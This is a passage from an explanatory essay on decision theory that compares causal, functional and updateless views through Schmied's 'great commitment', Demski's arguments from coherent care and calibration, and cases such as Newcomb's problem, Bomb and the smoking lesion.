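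In a comment under Schmied's post, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran defends more directly the idea that there are two separate questions. He thinks CDT is right about which act is rational, and FDT is right about which decision algorithm is rational. Newcomb's problem shows that the rational algorithm need not produce the rational act, though people naturally expect it to. Easwaran compares this to the conflict between act and rule utilitarianism.

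### Schmied's great commitment

Schmied wants to keep UDT's advice without calling each recommended act rational. Schmied proposes making one general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Schmied calls this "the great commitment" and says making it is beneficial by definition. Decision theory would then study which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" would study how people should bind their future selves to act irrationally. Schmied thinks people can bind themselves this way because they already do so on a small scale when they tell themselves to get up early and then do it. Whether anyone could keep such a commitment while looking at a bomb is, as Schmied says, an empirical question.

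According to Schmied, Global CDT falls short of this in two ways. It splits what should be a single idea, that one should act as one would have committed oneself to act, into separate judgements about dispositions, rules and characters. It also fails in a version of Omega's game where the coin is deterministic. If the laws of nature had always settled that the coin would land tails, the world where it landed heads was never possible. An agent that updates therefore gives that world no weight after seeing tails, even when judging dispositions. If the agent had never imagined such a game, it may also have no earlier disposition to fall back on. An agent following the great commitment doesn't need one, because it can still work out what it would have been good to commit to.

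MacAskill could answer part of this by pointing out that the great commitment is itself a disposition, which Global CDT can recommend adopting on Monday, before anyone has tossed a coin or made a prediction. The agent doesn't have to imagine every game in advance to see that a general commitment would help. Schmied is right that Global CDT stops endorsing the commitment in a particular case once the agent knows it has lost the toss, but an agent that has already made a binding commitment no longer needs the endorsement.

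Schmied's own proposal has a similar gap. Another commenter argues that the great commitment would make people updateless only about what they learn afterwards, because a full commitment looks worse by the theory they hold at the time. For a causal agent, this is the problem with Son of CDT. Schmied replies in a footnote that this hardly matters for humans, since nobody has studied their earlier selves closely enough to tell whether they would adopt FDT or only make the great commitment.

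That may well be true of predictors, but it helps less with friends, who often form their trust long before anyone reads about decision theory. Alice could have had some idea last week of whether Bob would talk, even if she can't distinguish FDT from the great commitment. The claim doesn't help the causal resident at the lake either, because her neighbours' choices don't depend on a prediction of her choice. Schmied accepts that the great commitment doesn't settle what depends on what, and treats this as a separate question.

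### An agent divided against itself

Demski's *Coherent Care*, an essay inspired mainly by the dialogue *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, argues against saying that CDT is right about acts and UDT about policies. Demski thinks this overlooks that an agent is a set of related decisions with a shared purpose. An organism is similar because its parts, such as a heart that pumps blood and teeth that suit its food, mostly work together. Good advice serves the agent's purpose, so it shouldn't set one of the agent's decisions against another.

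CDT advises the agent to pay on Monday for a contract that stops it from taking the $1,000, but on Wednesday the agent would pay to undo this. Its goals haven't changed, and it has learned nothing about what is in the box. Even if Monday's advice concerns a policy and Wednesday's concerns an act, the agent would still pay both the lawyer and whoever sells the release.

Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* describes a similar complaint by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. The simplest argument for taking both boxes is that nobody should choose an act they know will leave them worse off than some identifiable alternative. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a matching principle for sequences of choices. He gives an example where CDT obeys the first principle but breaks the second, and concludes that the first is unmotivated. A causal theorist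 can reply that someone deciding on Wednesday controls only Wednesday's choice. Demski would answer that advice about Wednesday's choice alone isn't advice for the whole agent.

It isn't obvious how much conflict Demski's principle rules out. One test Demski suggests is whether some other way of deciding would be better from the standpoint of every decision the agent faces. We can apply it by comparing agents' average results at each point. Agents who would leave the $1,000 average $990,000, whether we count them on Monday or on Thursday, while those who would take both boxes average $11,000. Taking both boxes therefore fails the test. In Bomb, agents who have seen the bomb lose $100 if they take Right and burn to death if they take Left. A policy of taking Left is worse from their standpoint, so the test doesn't count against taking Right.

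Demski accepts that an agent can sometimes ignore outcomes that didn't happen. It may care only about the real world, and treat learning how Omega's coin landed as part of finding out what it cares about. Such an agent can keep its $100 without its decisions conflicting. Demski says this picture is unfinished. As it stands, the argument from shared purpose is a good reason to leave the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, but a weaker reason to pay Omega or burn to death.

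### Problems an agent can really face

Demski's other argument builds on the demand, already made in the dispute over Bomb, that every decision problem come with a procedure for putting agents into it. A problem is calibrated for an agent if the probabilities we assign match what happens when agents of that kind go through the procedure.

The smoking lesion fails this requirement for CDT. Suppose we tell 1,000 causal agents, all of whom would enjoy smoking, that a tenth of people have the lesion and that most smokers have it. All of them smoke. About 100 have the lesion, so only a tenth of the smokers have it, and what we told them is false. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that EDT has the same problem, because in a population of evidential agents nobody would smoke, so smoking couldn't be correlated with the lesion. Demski thinks it is unfair to misdescribe a situation to an agent and then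 blame it for choosing badly.

Newcomb's problem is calibrated in this sense. Of 100 causal agents who go through Tuesday's examination, about 99 find the closed box empty, as we told them to expect. Of 100 updateless agents, about 99 find it full. Demski argues that if we judge ways of deciding by their average results on calibrated problems, the theories are no longer answers to different questions, and UDT is the best. But this standard averages over everyone who goes through the examination, and a causal theorist can reject it here for the same reason as in Bomb.

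Lewis objected to a requirement of this kind in his 1981 article. He granted that a fully rational agent, who knows itself well, may never face a Newcomb problem, but he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Demski answers that this makes sense if decision theory is about giving advice, but someone designing an agent doesn't add flaws on purpose. Still, he admits that real agents can be badly wrong about their circumstances, and he would like to eventually replace calibration with guarantees about what an agent can learn.

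A stricter form of calibration favours theories that update. It requires an agent's beliefs to be accurate even when the agent exists only in a predictor's imagination. Omega couldn't imagine someone who is certain that the coin landed tails, only someone who knows that it appears to have landed tails and that the scene may be imaginary. That agent could work out what to do from its current beliefs, much like the causal agent that suspects it is a simulation. Demski prefers the looser form because it seems to allow more kinds of problem, though he could imagine deciding that the two are equally general.

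Demski concedes that UDT has a disadvantage. A calibrated problem gives an agent the beliefs it needs at each decision, but not a prior, so an updateless agent has to supply its own. UDT identifies the best way of deciding for each problem, but no single way that is best for all of them. A CDT agent can decide using its current beliefs, including its beliefs about causes. Demski thinks the disadvantage is small for an agent with a built-in prior and large for one that acquires new concepts.
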